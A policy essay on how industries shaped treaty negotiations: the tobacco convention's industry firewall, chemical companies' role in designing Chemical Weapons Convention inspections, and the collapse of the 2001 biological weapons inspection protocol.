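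Company laboratories probably hold some of the missing knowledge. A panel of twelve experts chosen by governments met in 2019 to find out why so few countries had applied these rules. Its report, reissued by WHO FCTC (2023), says that officials repeatedly had trouble getting information from the industry. But it also lists shortages of laboratories, trained staff and money, poor understanding of the rules, and companies' threats to sue. Bringing companies into the talks would not solve most of these problems. The parties also wrote the guidelines and twice extended them after the firewall was in place, so it did not prevent them from doing technical work.

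Political disagreement explains the delay after 2016 better than the firewall does, though the two are hard to separate if companies encouraged the disagreement. Even the Global Alliance for Tobacco Control's *Implementation of Articles 9 and 10 of the WHO FCTC* (2025), a briefing by a coalition of health campaigners, supported postponing further work on the guidelines and helping countries apply them instead, so industry pressure was probably not the only cause. Delegates to the 2025 session formed a drafting group the day before it closed. They agreed on informal consultations, and none of the session's fourteen formal decisions dealt with product contents.

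Governments also inherited some measurement methods from the industry. The traditional machine test for tar and nicotine, published by the standards body ISO, takes a 35-millilitre puff lasting two seconds once a minute and leaves open the tiny ventilation holes in the filter. Smokers often draw harder and cover the holes with their lips or fingers, so a "light" cigarette could score low in the laboratory and still deliver plenty of nicotine and tar. Tobacco company scientists were prominent in the ISO committee responsible for the test, and the companies' research association did much of the preparatory work. Keeping companies out of the treaty conference did not change their position at ISO.

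The WHO has built up its own laboratory network, TobLabNet, to develop independent test methods. This work takes time, and the network has to keep up with new products. When the expert panel met, the network was still working on methods for e-cigarette liquids and heated tobacco, and the panel asked the WHO to develop procedures for smokeless tobacco.

The treaty on smuggling raised a similar problem. Philip Morris International had developed Codentify, a system for putting codes on packs, and licensed it to its main competitors, who then promoted it to governments. The companies knew their production lines and could offer a system that already worked. Critics objected that the companies, which had paid the European Union under agreements over smuggled cigarettes, should not supply the system used to check their own supply chains. In 2016 the companies passed Codentify to a separate firm,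 Inexto, but the critics noted that its managers included former Philip Morris employees.

The European Union shows how hard it is to keep to the protocol's limit on dealings with manufacturers. Its tracking system has run since 2019, yet the European Commission still lacks a reliable estimate of the illegal market, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Combating the illicit trade in tobacco in the EU* (2026). Tobacco companies commissioned the studies behind some of the most quoted figures. *EU Is Failing To Stem Illegal Tobacco Trade And Rising Health Risks* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that the auditors want the Commission to improve independent data by 2029 and to promote strict transparency rules for contact with manufacturers by 2028. Meanwhile, the companies have plenty of such contact and spend about €8 million a year on lobbying in the EU, according to Euronews' *Hundreds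 of meetings, €8 million yearly* (2026).

### The case for letting them in

The talks exclude growers and vapers as well as cigarette makers. An Indian farmers' federation said growers had become "victims of policy decisions taken without their voice". Vapers' groups object to the secrecy, and to delegates discussing products vapers use without hearing from them. In 2025 the secretariat offered webcasts and published verbatim records of the plenary meetings, but it kept the documents delegates were working on behind a password for parties and observers.

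The strongest argument against the firewall concerns e-cigarettes. The firewall assumes that the tobacco industry's interests conflict irreconcilably with public health, which is persuasive for cigarettes but less obviously true of e-cigarettes. E-cigarettes expose users to far fewer toxic substances than smoking does, so a smoker who switches completely is very likely better off. A company selling them could, on this view, make money while reducing disease. The counterargument is that the big companies sell both kinds of product, can profit from people who use both, and can recruit teenagers who would never have smoked. Health researchers disagree about whether the benefit or the harm is larger, and the answer depends on the country and its rules. Delegates have good reason to hear evidence on both sides.

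Many of the groups making this case have financial ties to the industry. Tobacco Tactics, a project of tobacco-control researchers at the University of Bath, reports that the Consumer Choice Center, which has taken tobacco money, set up and funds the World Vapers' Alliance. The same organisation paid the consultancy of the founder of We Vape, a British campaign, more than US$800,000 over 2023 and 2024. British American Tobacco privately called the growers' international association a front. But the Coalition of Asia Pacific Tobacco Harm Reduction Advocates says it has no industry funding and that governments misuse Article 5.3 to shut it out. Tobacco Tactics describes the coalition's appearances at an event run by an industry-aligned group but reports no payments to the coalition.

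A group's funding is a good reason to check its evidence, but it doesn't make the evidence wrong. Harm-reduction advocates often point out that tobacco-control campaigners have backers too, including the philanthropist Michael Bloomberg. The excluded side has also been able to get its arguments to delegates. In 2025 one prominent advocate, Clive Bates, sent them a seven-document "survival guide", and a sympathetic government proposed a draft decision. The complaint about exclusion is stronger for users with no industry ties. The 2018 accreditation rules could let groups of such users attend after checking their funding, but outsiders can't easily tell how often they attend.

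### Attempts to copy the firewall

Campaigners have asked for similar protection in other negotiations, including those on climate and plastics. In 2014 the UN Human Rights Council set up a working group to draft a treaty on business and human rights. Some early drafts contained a clause similar to Article 5.3 but covering business in general. However, the working group did not exclude business from its own meetings, and the International Organisation of Employers attended as an observer. By the group's eleventh session, in October 2025, governments still had not agreed on a treaty.

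The tobacco rule is difficult to apply to other treaties because it covers one industry with one main product. A treaty on business and human rights covers nearly every company in the world, and their interests do not all conflict with its aims. Negotiators could exclude firms accused of abuses, but they would first need to agree on which accusations justify exclusion.

The pandemic agreement that the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025 presents a different obstacle. Some health campaigners wanted stronger protection against conflicts of interest, like the tobacco treaty's. But governments needed drug companies to carry out a central part of the deal. Countries are to share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens quickly. In return, participating manufacturers are to sign contracts with the WHO to provide a target of 20 percent of their pandemic vaccines, tests and treatments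 as they produce them, at least half of it donated.

The WHO can regulate a company's contract without giving the company a vote on the rules, but it can hardly refuse to talk to a company whose signature it needs. Governments left the detailed terms of this exchange to an annex, which they were still negotiating in October 2026 (Patnaik, 2026, *Most Countries Give Thumps Up for UN Political Declaration on Pandemics*).

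## How did chemical companies help design inspections of their own plants?

The governments that banned chemical weapons depended on private companies, much as the WHO depends on vaccine makers. They could order their armies to destroy stockpiles, but to stop anyone from making new weapons, they also had to inspect ordinary factories, which companies owned and few diplomats understood. So they designed the inspections with the industry's help.

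The result was the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids its parties to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons. Representatives of 130 states attended the signing in Paris in January 1993, and the treaty took effect on 29 April 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, verifies compliance by checking the parties' declarations and sending inspectors.

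### Ordinary plants, dangerous chemicals

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned using poison gas in war, but not making or storing it. Governments had discussed a fuller ban since the 1960s, and the subject became urgent in 1984, when UN investigators confirmed that mustard gas had been used in the Iran-Iraq War. McCormack's *Some Australian Efforts to Promote Chemical Weapons Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* recounts news reports from that year that Iraq was also preparing to make the nerve gas sarin, using Western chemicals and equipment that private West German firms had installed.

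Many of the chemicals involved have everyday uses. In 1997, the American law firm Pillsbury Madison & Sutro wrote *The Chemical Weapons Convention* for its clients and listed ballpoint pen makers among the businesses the treaty would affect. Certain ink solvents are precursors of mustard gas, meaning it can be made from them. The treaty therefore defines a chemical weapon largely by purpose. A toxic chemical or precursor counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry, farming or medicine, and holds it in types and amounts that fit that use.

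To judge purpose, an inspector needs to see production records, pipes, storage tanks and sometimes samples, which a competitor would also like to see. *CWC Industry Outreach III* (Burck and Snyder, 1995) collects the scripts of six seminars that the US government held to prepare companies for the treaty. One speaker explained that much of a chemical company's know-how has no patent protection and may consist of the order in which workers add ingredients or the use of a common chemical as a catalyst. A sample from the right pipe could reveal such a secret, and the person taking it would be an international official not subject to American law.

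### From plant visits to Canberra

Scientists brought negotiators and industry experts together before governments did. *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2012) describes how the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI gathered experts from East and West between 1970 and 1972 to study whether anyone could verify that a country was not making nerve agents. Their idea was to keep accounts of phosphorus, which nerve agents contain. From 1974 Pugwash, an international disarmament movement of scientists, held workshops on chemical weapons, and in the late 1970s it took participants to chemical plants in West Germany, the United States and Sweden. Trapp, a former OPCW official, credits these meetings with letting negotiators and industry experts discuss questions that were not yet ready for formal talks.

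The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the US industry's trade association, began lobbying on the treaty in the late 1970s. It later worked with its European counterpart and with associations in Canada, Australia, Japan and Brazil. Its representatives met American officials regularly in Washington, and for five years they travelled annually to Geneva to meet the diplomats. The talks took place there in the Conference on Disarmament, which had 39 member states by the end of the talks and no seat for companies.

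Australia thought these contacts were too limited, and in September 1989 it hosted the Government-Industry Conference against Chemical Weapons in Canberra. Governments and chemical companies from 66 states attended. According to McCormack, this was the first time that industry representatives from all the major producing and exporting countries had met to discuss how the treaty would work. They declared their support for a ban and promised to cooperate. Afterwards, he writes, the industry continued to consult closely with the national delegations.

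McCormack, who is writing about Australia's contributions, says nobody had substantially involved the industry before 1989. That is hard to reconcile with the American association's yearly trips to Geneva. The conference probably mattered most to companies in countries without such a strong association, and as a public commitment that firms would later find awkward to abandon.

### Trial inspections

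Governments tested inspections at real sites years before they agreed on the rules. The archive of the Harvard Sussex Program on chemical and biological weapons lists a report on a trial inspection in the chemical industry that Australia gave the negotiators in June 1986. In August 1990, Canada reported on its second trial, in which inspectors at a Merck Frosst pharmaceutical site near Montreal tracked a chemical standing in for a weapons precursor. The trial concentrated on how the plant used and blended the chemical, and one of its aims was to find out how an inspection would affect business secrets. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992) lists further trials by Switzerland, Australia and Spain during the last year of the talks.

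The clearest case of a trial changing the treaty comes from Britain, and it involved military sites. Officials there staged six practice runs of a challenge inspection, which one government can demand when it suspects another of cheating. Cooper (1990), who advised the British delegation in Geneva, describes in *Inspections on Request* what went wrong in the early ones. The hosts granted access a little at a time. When the inspectors finally got into a building and found it empty, they became more suspicious and demanded more access.

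The British then tried a method they called random selective access. At an air force station that stored nuclear weapons, the hosts let the inspectors choose 20 percent of the visible bunkers to enter. The hosts covered sensitive objects inside those bunkers before opening them, while the inspectors watched to make sure nobody removed anything. Because the hosts could not predict the choice, hiding chemical weapons in any bunker would have risked discovery. But the inspectors saw too few bunkers to work out what the base held. At a site that made parts for nuclear weapons, the hosts divided one building into about forty zones and used the same method. The final treaty lists "random selective access" among the ways a state may protect sensitive places during a challenge inspection.

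The effect of the Australian and Canadian plant trials is harder to trace, since several countries were running trials while the text was changing for other reasons. The American trials, which the government ran with volunteer companies, were meant to test which procedures worked and how much trouble an inspection caused a plant. Companies also learned about their own weaknesses. At one American site, government staff carried out a trial inspection while a company engineer played an industrial spy, and the managers learned which secrets a visitor could pick up.

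One rule in the treaty does address an industry complaint about intrusion. A plant site may contain dozens of separate plants, and companies worried that one declared chemical would open the whole site to inspectors. Under the draft treaty, companies would generally make declarations for the site, but inspections would focus on the individual plant, as the committee's chairman, the German diplomat Adolf Ritter von Wagner, explained in the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note* (1992). He noted that this apparently technical distinction had caused some of the most stubborn disputes in the talks.

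### Why the companies wanted a treaty

The chemical industry had much less to lose from its treaty than tobacco companies, which opposed theirs because it was meant to shrink their sales. Mike Walls of the Chemical Manufacturers Association told the 1995 seminars that no commercial company in the United States made chemical weapons, so a ban would not take any business from its members. The ban also gave them a chance to look responsible in public, which mattered after reports of German firms' involvement in a Libyan weapons plant at Rabta had embarrassed the firms and their government.

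Governments were already considering inspections, and Walls said the industry's most important reason for taking part was that a "significantly more restrictive" treaty would have resulted if it had stayed away. He had an interest in saying so, because he was telling member companies what their association had achieved for them. But the government's speaker, an official of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, broadly agreed. The official said that American negotiators had defended the industry's positions on trade secrets, written agreements for each inspected plant and limits to intrusion, and that these positions were now in the treaty.

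Companies also worried about exports. After the Iraqi revelations, Western governments restricted sales of certain chemicals, but their lists differed. In 1985 Australia brought 15 exporting countries together to coordinate their controls. By the early 1990s this Australia Group had 22 members and a list of 54 chemicals. The treaty promised something closer to one set of rules. Treaty members were not to keep restrictions on trade with each other that conflicted with its purpose, although they argued for years about what that meant for the Australia Group. Trade with countries outside the treaty would become harder, and three years after it took effect, companies in member states could no longer trade many precursors with non-members.

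This gave American companies a strong reason to want the United States to join the treaty. Joining required a two-thirds majority in the Senate, and the industry worked to win it. Walls's association spoke at the government's seminars and proposed wording for the law to implement the treaty. At its suggestion, the 1994 draft of that law declared a national policy of keeping the burden on business as small as possible. The draft also exempted everything that companies submitted under the treaty from the Freedom of Information Act, which Walls called perhaps the most important provision for the industry. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect. Even with the industry's support, the treaty received only seven more votes than it needed, and without that support it might have failed. Trapp thinks the industry's backing was critical to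 ratification in many countries.

### How the inspections work

The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much legitimate industry needs them. A fourth category covers plants that make other organic chemicals in bulk and might be able to switch to making weapons. The table gives the annual amounts at which a company must declare its activity and at which inspectors may make routine visits.

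| Category | Examples | Declare above | Routine inspection above | Notice | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents and their closest precursors, with little or no commercial use | sarin, mustard gas | 100 grams | every declared facility | 24 hours | set for each facility |
| Schedule 2: precursors and toxic chemicals with some commercial use | thiodiglycol | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
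| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry makes in large quantities | phosgene, phosphorus trichloride | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | many, including some plastics and drug ingredients | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Inspectors can ask for more time, but the host may refuse. The Schedule 2 rules cover companies that make, process or consume the chemical, while the Schedule 3 rules cover only companies that make, import or export it. Whether a company has to file declarations and receive inspections depends on the amount of the chemical it handles, but the ban on chemical weapons applies to any amount.

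Each country has a national authority that collects the companies' declarations and forwards them to the OPCW, so companies don't deal directly with the international inspectors until a visit. For many plants, the country and the OPCW also sign a facility agreement, which sets out the areas, records and sampling points the inspectors will normally use. The treaty requires one for Schedule 1 facilities, and for Schedule 2 plants unless both sides agree to do without it. The company is not a party to the agreement, though the American draft law gave it a role in the negotiations.

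A confidentiality annex allows the OPCW to collect only the minimum information it needs. Its employees see confidential data only if their work requires it, and they sign a secrecy agreement that lasts until five years after they leave. Samples go to laboratories under a code, so the chemists do not know which plant they came from. The director-general must report every year on how the staff have protected confidential data, and he can waive the immunity of an employee who leaks it so that a court can try them. The industry had pressed for these protections, and the speaker on trade secrets at the American seminars said that the treaty included most of the industry's recommendations. Pillsbury Madison & Sutro still warned clients that a company whose secrets leaked would probably not recover its full losses.

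Unlike with routine inspections, any party can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory, including at a plant that has declared nothing. The Executive Council, a body of 41 member states that oversees the OPCW's work, has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only by a three-quarters majority, and only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. The accused government may learn of the inspection as little as 12 hours before the team lands, although it can then take several days to let the inspectors into the site.

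During the visit, the government may use what the treaty calls managed access. It can cover equipment, turn off computers, admit only one inspector to a room or restrict chemical analysis to the listed chemicals and their traces. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in another way. In the negotiations, some delegations had wanted almost unrestricted entry, while others would have let the host limit inspectors, in exceptional cases, to flying over the site.

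### A plant that makes an ink solvent

Suppose a plant made 50 tonnes of thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor, last year and sold it to ink makers. Thiodiglycol is in the part of Schedule 2 where declarations start at 1 tonne a year and routine inspections at 10 tonnes. The company must therefore report how much it made, the plant's capacity, what buyers use the chemical for and how much it exported to each country. It may not export any to Egypt, Israel, North Korea or South Sudan, the four states still outside the treaty in September 2025.

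The OPCW then gives the government 48 hours' notice of a visit. A team of perhaps nine or ten people arrives, listens to a safety briefing and spends up to four days on the site. Its main task resembles an audit. If the records show that 46 tonnes left the plant, 3 tonnes are in storage and 1 tonne went to waste, the inspectors can check these figures against the shipping papers, the contents of the tank and the waste system. They look for pipes that could carry the chemical to an undeclared building. They may also ask the company to take samples to confirm that the plant has not made mustard gas.

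The company can tape over prices in its records and put a sheet over an unrelated reactor. Under plans officials described in 1995, inspectors would take two instant photographs each time so that the company could keep one. If the test on site is inconclusive, half of the sample goes to an outside laboratory and the company keeps the other half. The inspectors then report what they found and any discrepancies they could not resolve. The treaty's parties, not the inspectors, decide whether the country has broken it.

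Under the thresholds, the plant's customers have different obligations. An ink maker that mixes 5 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year into its products has to declare it but will not receive routine inspections. One that mixes in half a tonne does not have to declare anything.

If another government suspects that this small ink maker is producing mustard gas, it can demand a challenge inspection. If the ink maker wants to keep inspectors out of the room where it mixes its most valuable ink, it could let them choose other rooms at random to inspect, or let them take a sample from the drain outside and test it only for mustard gas and its breakdown products. Refusing entry without offering an alternative would breach the treaty.

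### How far did the rules bend?

The companies got much of what they wanted, but the evidence that this weakened the ban, and so amounted to capture, is stronger for some rules than for others.

Plants that make only hydrocarbons or only explosives do not have to declare themselves as producers of other organic chemicals, which leaves out much of the petrochemical industry. The hydrocarbon exemption makes technical sense because hydrocarbons contain only carbon and hydrogen, while nerve agents and mustard gas contain elements such as phosphorus, sulfur or chlorine. The reason for exempting explosives plants, which routinely handle hazardous reactions, is less obvious. Companies also had a chance to influence how widely the exemption would apply. In 1995 officials had still not settled what counted as a hydrocarbon plant, and Walls urged companies to take part in a meeting on the subject in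 The Hague that June.

Company lobbying alone cannot explain the high thresholds for Schedule 3 inspections, because developing countries also wanted lighter inspections, for partly different reasons. Von Wagner acknowledged that the thresholds were near the high end of the figures under discussion and that some delegations had repeatedly objected to covering only producers. But he wrote that this part of the draft reflected the essence of a proposal by twelve countries: Algeria, China, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Iran, Kenya, Mexico, Myanmar, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Zaire. None of them was home to the Western associations that lobbied in Geneva.

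Von Wagner also had to choose between inspecting a few kinds of plant closely and many kinds lightly. He chose a broad requirement to declare other organic chemical plants but delayed inspecting them until the fourth year, so that governments could learn from experience first. The thresholds best suit a treaty aimed at armies. Governments have declared and destroyed 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of* (2025), so a plant making a few tonnes of a precursor matters little by comparison. The thresholds do much less against a small group like the one that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

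The United States restricted inspections more than the treaty allows. Its 1998 law implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and it bars inspectors from sending samples taken in the country to laboratories abroad. The treaty includes no such veto, and it lets inspectors send samples to laboratories approved by the OPCW. Some of those are American, so outside analysis is still possible, but other governments may trust a test less if it is done in the country under inspection.

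These restrictions seem to have come more from senators worried about sovereignty than from the chemical industry. In 1995, Walls's association sought more modest changes, including clearer limits on the scope of inspections, a firm right for companies to help negotiate facility agreements and milder penalties for paperwork offences. The seminar speakers had also told companies to expect some samples to go to outside laboratories. The industry still benefited from the restriction on samples.

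A more serious weakness concerns the link between routine and challenge inspections. The International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA), which represents about 80 percent of world chemical production, set out its position for the treaty's 2008 review conference in *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*. ICCA said the industry had always understood routine visits as a way to build confidence, not to detect violations. It argued that a government that suspected a violation should request a challenge inspection, and that the OPCW should not make routine visits more intensive.

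That division of labour works only if governments use challenge inspections, the treaty's strongest tool, and by October 2025 none had ever requested one. Syria's case makes it hard to believe that this was because good routine inspections had made them unnecessary, as von Wagner had hoped they usually would. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, and the OPCW, whose staff investigated by other means, was never able to confirm that its declaration was complete. The OPCW later identified Syrian armed forces as responsible for some chemical attacks and concluded that the former government had repeatedly tried to mislead it about a secret weapons programme.

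Governments bear most of the responsibility for the lack of challenge inspections, since only they can request one. A challenge is a public accusation, and a government that makes one may embarrass itself if the inspectors find nothing, or invite a challenge in return. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), the director-general reminded governments that his staff cannot open an investigation on their own initiative. But the industry's view that routine inspections only build confidence makes the problem more serious. If that is all they do, and no one requests challenge inspections, a determined cheat with tidy records has less to fear than the treaty's text suggests.

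It is difficult for outsiders to judge how well the system works because the public cannot see what each company declared or what inspectors found at a particular plant. Some of this secrecy protects legitimate business secrets, and some is simply convenient for companies. The treaty leaves the final judgment on compliance to governments, which see much more than the public does.

### The companies and the inspectorate today

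Companies have no vote at the OPCW, but the treaty gives weight to their industry in allocating seats on the Executive Council. Each region has a set number of seats, and as a rule some go to the countries with the most significant chemical industries. Von Wagner reasoned that these countries would carry much of the burden of inspections. Their governments have good reason to listen to their chemical companies, although they must also answer for the treaty's security aims.

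The industry's everyday role is more practical. Companies have opened their plants for training inspectors, and they support the Associate Programme, a yearly course for specialists from member states that ran for about two months in 2025. At a three-day workshop in Kuala Lumpur, regulators and company staff from across Asia worked through the steps of an inspection, from reviewing a declaration to receiving the team. Indian Chemical News' *OPCW and Malaysia lead hands-on training to boost chemical weapons inspection readiness* describes it as the OPCW's first in-person course of its kind since 2022. National governments handle much of the remaining contact. In Britain, the minister must report to Parliament each year on declarations, inspections and licences, as in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

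The industry's complaints in 2008 were mainly about uneven enforcement. More than half of the treaty's parties had not passed the laws needed to carry it out fully, so some plants went undeclared. National rules for mixtures ranged from covering any product that contained a listed chemical to covering only products made mostly of it, so a company under strict rules at home could lose business to a competitor under lax ones. ICCA wanted better-informed inspectors who would choose plants according to the risk they posed. It also warned that the treaty's idea of a plant site suited the 1980s better than modern industrial parks. In these parks, many companies share pipes and waste treatment, and the site's manager may have no power to let inspectors into a tenant's building.

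By contrast, ICCA reported no major problems with trade secrets after eleven years of inspections. This is good evidence that the confidentiality rules worked, because leaks were the companies' greatest worry and they had good reason to complain about any. It also helps explain why companies accepted the inspectors so readily, although a similar plan for biological facilities failed.

The OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries by the end of August 2025, an average of about 170 a year since 1997. It planned 241 a year before the pandemic and 200 a year for 2024 and 2025, including 130 a year at plants making other organic chemicals. A return to 241 was expected by 2026.

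## Why did talks on inspecting biological facilities fail, and what part did companies play?

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans its parties from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins except for peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines. But it does not provide for inspections. A government that suspects another of cheating can only raise the matter with that government or complain to the UN Security Council.

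Many of the governments that negotiated the convention thought germ weapons had little military value, but they changed their minds after learning of secret Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes. In 1995, governments began negotiating a protocol, a supplementary treaty that would let inspectors into biological facilities. Many of them had just accepted chemical inspections under the treaty signed in 1993. The talks required consensus, so they collapsed when the United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001.

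### What the draft required

The talks' chairman, Tibor Tóth, issued a compromise text on 30 March 2001. It would have required governments to declare the facilities that would be most useful to a weapons maker. Inspectors would visit some of these sites at random, without any accusation of wrongdoing. They could also visit to clear up questions about a declaration. A government could request an investigation of a suspected attack or of any suspected site, declared or not.

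The biologist Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, who led a working group on biological weapons at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), defended the draft in *Allergic Reaction* (2001). She expected visits to push weapons programmes into riskier hiding places, not to uncover weapons. Citing a former CIA deputy director, she argued that a government would ideally hide a programme inside a commercial plant, where it could buy suitable equipment without attracting attention. If it had to declare the plant, an inspector might notice something odd, so the programme would have to move to a secret site.

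The visits were less intrusive than chemical inspections. Inspectors could not take samples, the host country controlled their access, and the declarations did not have to include confidential information. Most pharmaceutical plants did not have to be declared.

### What the drug companies objected to

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the drug makers' trade association, was the main group representing the industry in the United States. In August 2000, members of PhRMA and FAS (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues) published a joint article, *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*. Both groups supported yearly declarations and investigations of suspected violations. They disagreed about visits to sites that nobody suspected, which FAS considered essential but the companies thought were not worth the risk to trade secrets and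 a plant's reputation.

Biotechnology companies' secrets were harder to protect than those of chemical companies. Roger Majak, a Commerce Department official whose staff had hosted ten inspections of American chemical companies, explained why at a September 2000 hearing, published as the House Committee on Government Reform's *The Biological Weapon Convention* (2000). A chemical plant's secret is often a catalyst or a production step, which the company can cover up fairly easily, but a biotechnology company's secret may be the genetic material of a living organism. Anyone who took a sample could grow more of it, so Majak considered sampling "out of the question". A US law passed in 1999 stated that losing a single strain during an inspection could cost a company billions of dollars.

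Majak also doubted that inspectors could reliably recognise weapons work. Chemical inspectors can compare what enters a plant with what leaves it, but that doesn't work with microbes because they multiply. Breweries and bakeries use the same kinds of equipment as a weapons maker, and a modern plant can sterilise itself within hours. The subcommittee's chairman, Christopher Shays, pointed out that the same microbe and equipment could make a vaccine one day and a weapon the next. Inspections could therefore damage the reputations of companies doing legitimate work and still fail to detect weapons work elsewhere.

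PhRMA turned down Shays's invitation to testify, so the joint article is a better guide to what it wanted. In it, PhRMA asked for American legislation that would let a plant's managers, rather than the government, decide what visitors could see. It also wanted companies to help vet the inspectors. FAS supported both requests. The 2001 draft then banned sampling, which removed the companies' most serious technical objection to visits, but it kept the random visits.

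### What the trial visits found

Other countries, most of them American allies, reported to the negotiators on 12 trial visits. According to Rosenberg, half of these involved more than one country or foreign observers. All 12 reports concluded that visits would increase confidence in the convention and that hosts could protect confidential information.

The trials are good evidence on trade secrets, though most of the governments involved wanted a protocol, as did Rosenberg. They are weaker evidence on detection, because a trial at a plant that complies with the rules cannot show whether inspectors would catch a violation. UN inspections in Iraq are more relevant to detection. Rosenberg writes that inspectors there quickly spotted activities that did not fit a site's stated purpose, but found it much harder to get proof.

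The United States gave the negotiators no official trial reports. The Pentagon ran a trial visit at an American vaccine facility in October 1995, but Susan Koch, a Pentagon official, told the 2000 hearing only that it had shown the "unique challenges" of dealing with such advanced technology. In February 1994, Russian officials had visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana under an agreement between the United States, Britain and Russia. The State Department handled that visit poorly, which made American companies warier of foreign inspectors.

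The 1999 law also called for trial visits and investigations at industrial sites. Five years later the government had still not carried out the assessment the law required, according to *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004), a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and 14 industry scientists and managers. The 14 openly doubted the claim that nobody could verify the convention, and they designed trials to test that claim.

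Under the plan, inspectors would spend five days at a plant. They would tour the site, examine its collection of microbe strains, read records, interview staff and check the answers against each other, looking for activities that made no scientific or commercial sense. In routine inspections of manufacturing plants, they would automatically sample only the finished product, which usually reveals less than the living strain that makes it. Companies could black out secrets unrelated to the treaty.

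The chemical industry helped with this plan. Will Carpenter of Monsanto, one of the 14, had represented chemical companies during the negotiations on the chemical weapons treaty. Mike Walls, who had spoken for those companies at the 1995 seminars, came to share what the industry had learned. The plan shows that experienced people in the drug industry thought inspections might work, but they did not speak for PhRMA, and the talks had failed three years earlier.

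### Why the United States said no

Donald Mahley, who led the American delegation, told the talks that the draft would put "national security and confidential business information at risk" (Dando and Whitby, 2025) and would not make compliance easier to verify. A review by several US agencies had found 37 serious problems with the text, according to the Issues in Science and Technology article *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, write that few governments had expected the United States to reject both the draft and the negotiating format.

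Some observers blamed the companies. In May 2001, Democracy Now!'s *Confidential Bush Administration Review Urges Scrapping Protocol Enforcing Ban of Biological Weapons* listed biotechnology and drug companies, along with the Pentagon, among the treaty's most powerful opponents. In answer to a question on the day of the rejection, Mahley said it was "incorrect" that drug industry lobbying had decided the matter (USINFO, *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001).

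Mahley had good reason to deny that companies were behind the decision, but Rosenberg, who called rejection "a stunning mistake", didn't put the main blame on them either. She wrote that officials had encouraged the industry's criticism and used it to hide their own concerns. By mid-2001 the trade associations were avoiding any position on the final draft. Since neither a defender nor a critic of the decision mainly blamed the companies, they probably did not make it.

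Companies did influence the draft, however. Rosenberg blames American negotiators for two provisions that suited the industry: the ban on samples during visits and the host's control over access. She also says that in 2001 the United States opposed declaring any production plants except those that made vaccines. American officials then complained that the draft was too weak and left out relevant facilities. Protecting the companies had made the protocol less useful and therefore easier to reject.

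By Rosenberg's account, European companies instead worked with their governments on policies that supported the protocol, although many belonged to the same multinationals as the American firms. She names no companies, so this is thin evidence. If she is right, the risk to trade secrets cannot fully explain the American industry's position, because the European firms had similar secrets. Differences between the governments may explain the contrast. Ward, who was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, recalls in *The BWC Protocol* (2004) that the European Union wanted a system modelled on the chemical treaty, while officials in Washington were split over whether that model suited biology.

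There is stronger evidence that the United States wanted to protect its own biodefence work, its research on defending against germ weapons. The Pentagon planned to spend well over $5 billion on defence against chemical and biological weapons between 2002 and 2007. Koch testified that declarations must not reveal "gaps and vulnerabilities" in American defences, and US negotiators insisted on limiting which biodefence facilities governments would have to declare. That September, however, an editorial in the Harvard Sussex Program's *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (2001) argued that routinely declaring biodefence work would reassure other countries, whereas leaks of the same information to the press could encourage them to start banned programmes. It is hard to say how much the wish to protect biodefence work influenced the final decision, because the government did not publish the details of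 its review.

Inspection was also technically difficult. Edward Lacey, a State Department official, told Congress two weeks before the rejection that a country needs many tons of a chemical agent for a significant military capability but only pounds of a biological one (House Committee on Government Reform, *Biological Weapons Convention Protocols*, 2001). It could make those pounds in a small room with no distinguishing features. Whether the work was legal would depend on its owner's intent, which inspectors cannot see.

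But the United States had known this since at least 1991, when it blocked an earlier attempt to open negotiations for much the same reason. Mahley told Congress in 2000 that his government had never expected the protocol to make the convention verifiable by American standards. It wanted more openness, which might make cheating harder, and most other governments thought that was worth having. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) counts more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states as ready to finish the protocol from Tóth's text. So the technical problem explains the rejection only when combined with a new administration's view that a treaty that could not reliably catch cheats had little value.

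Ward thinks the talks would have failed anyway. Russia, which he suspected of hiding a weapons programme, wanted the protocol to treat any facility holding less than a set amount of germs as innocent. Iran, China, India and Pakistan led demands that would have abolished the Australia Group, which coordinates export controls. In May 2001 China, Iran, Pakistan and others called for a return to the older, unfinished draft. Because the talks required consensus, a few such governments could have blocked the protocol even with more than 50 others in favour.

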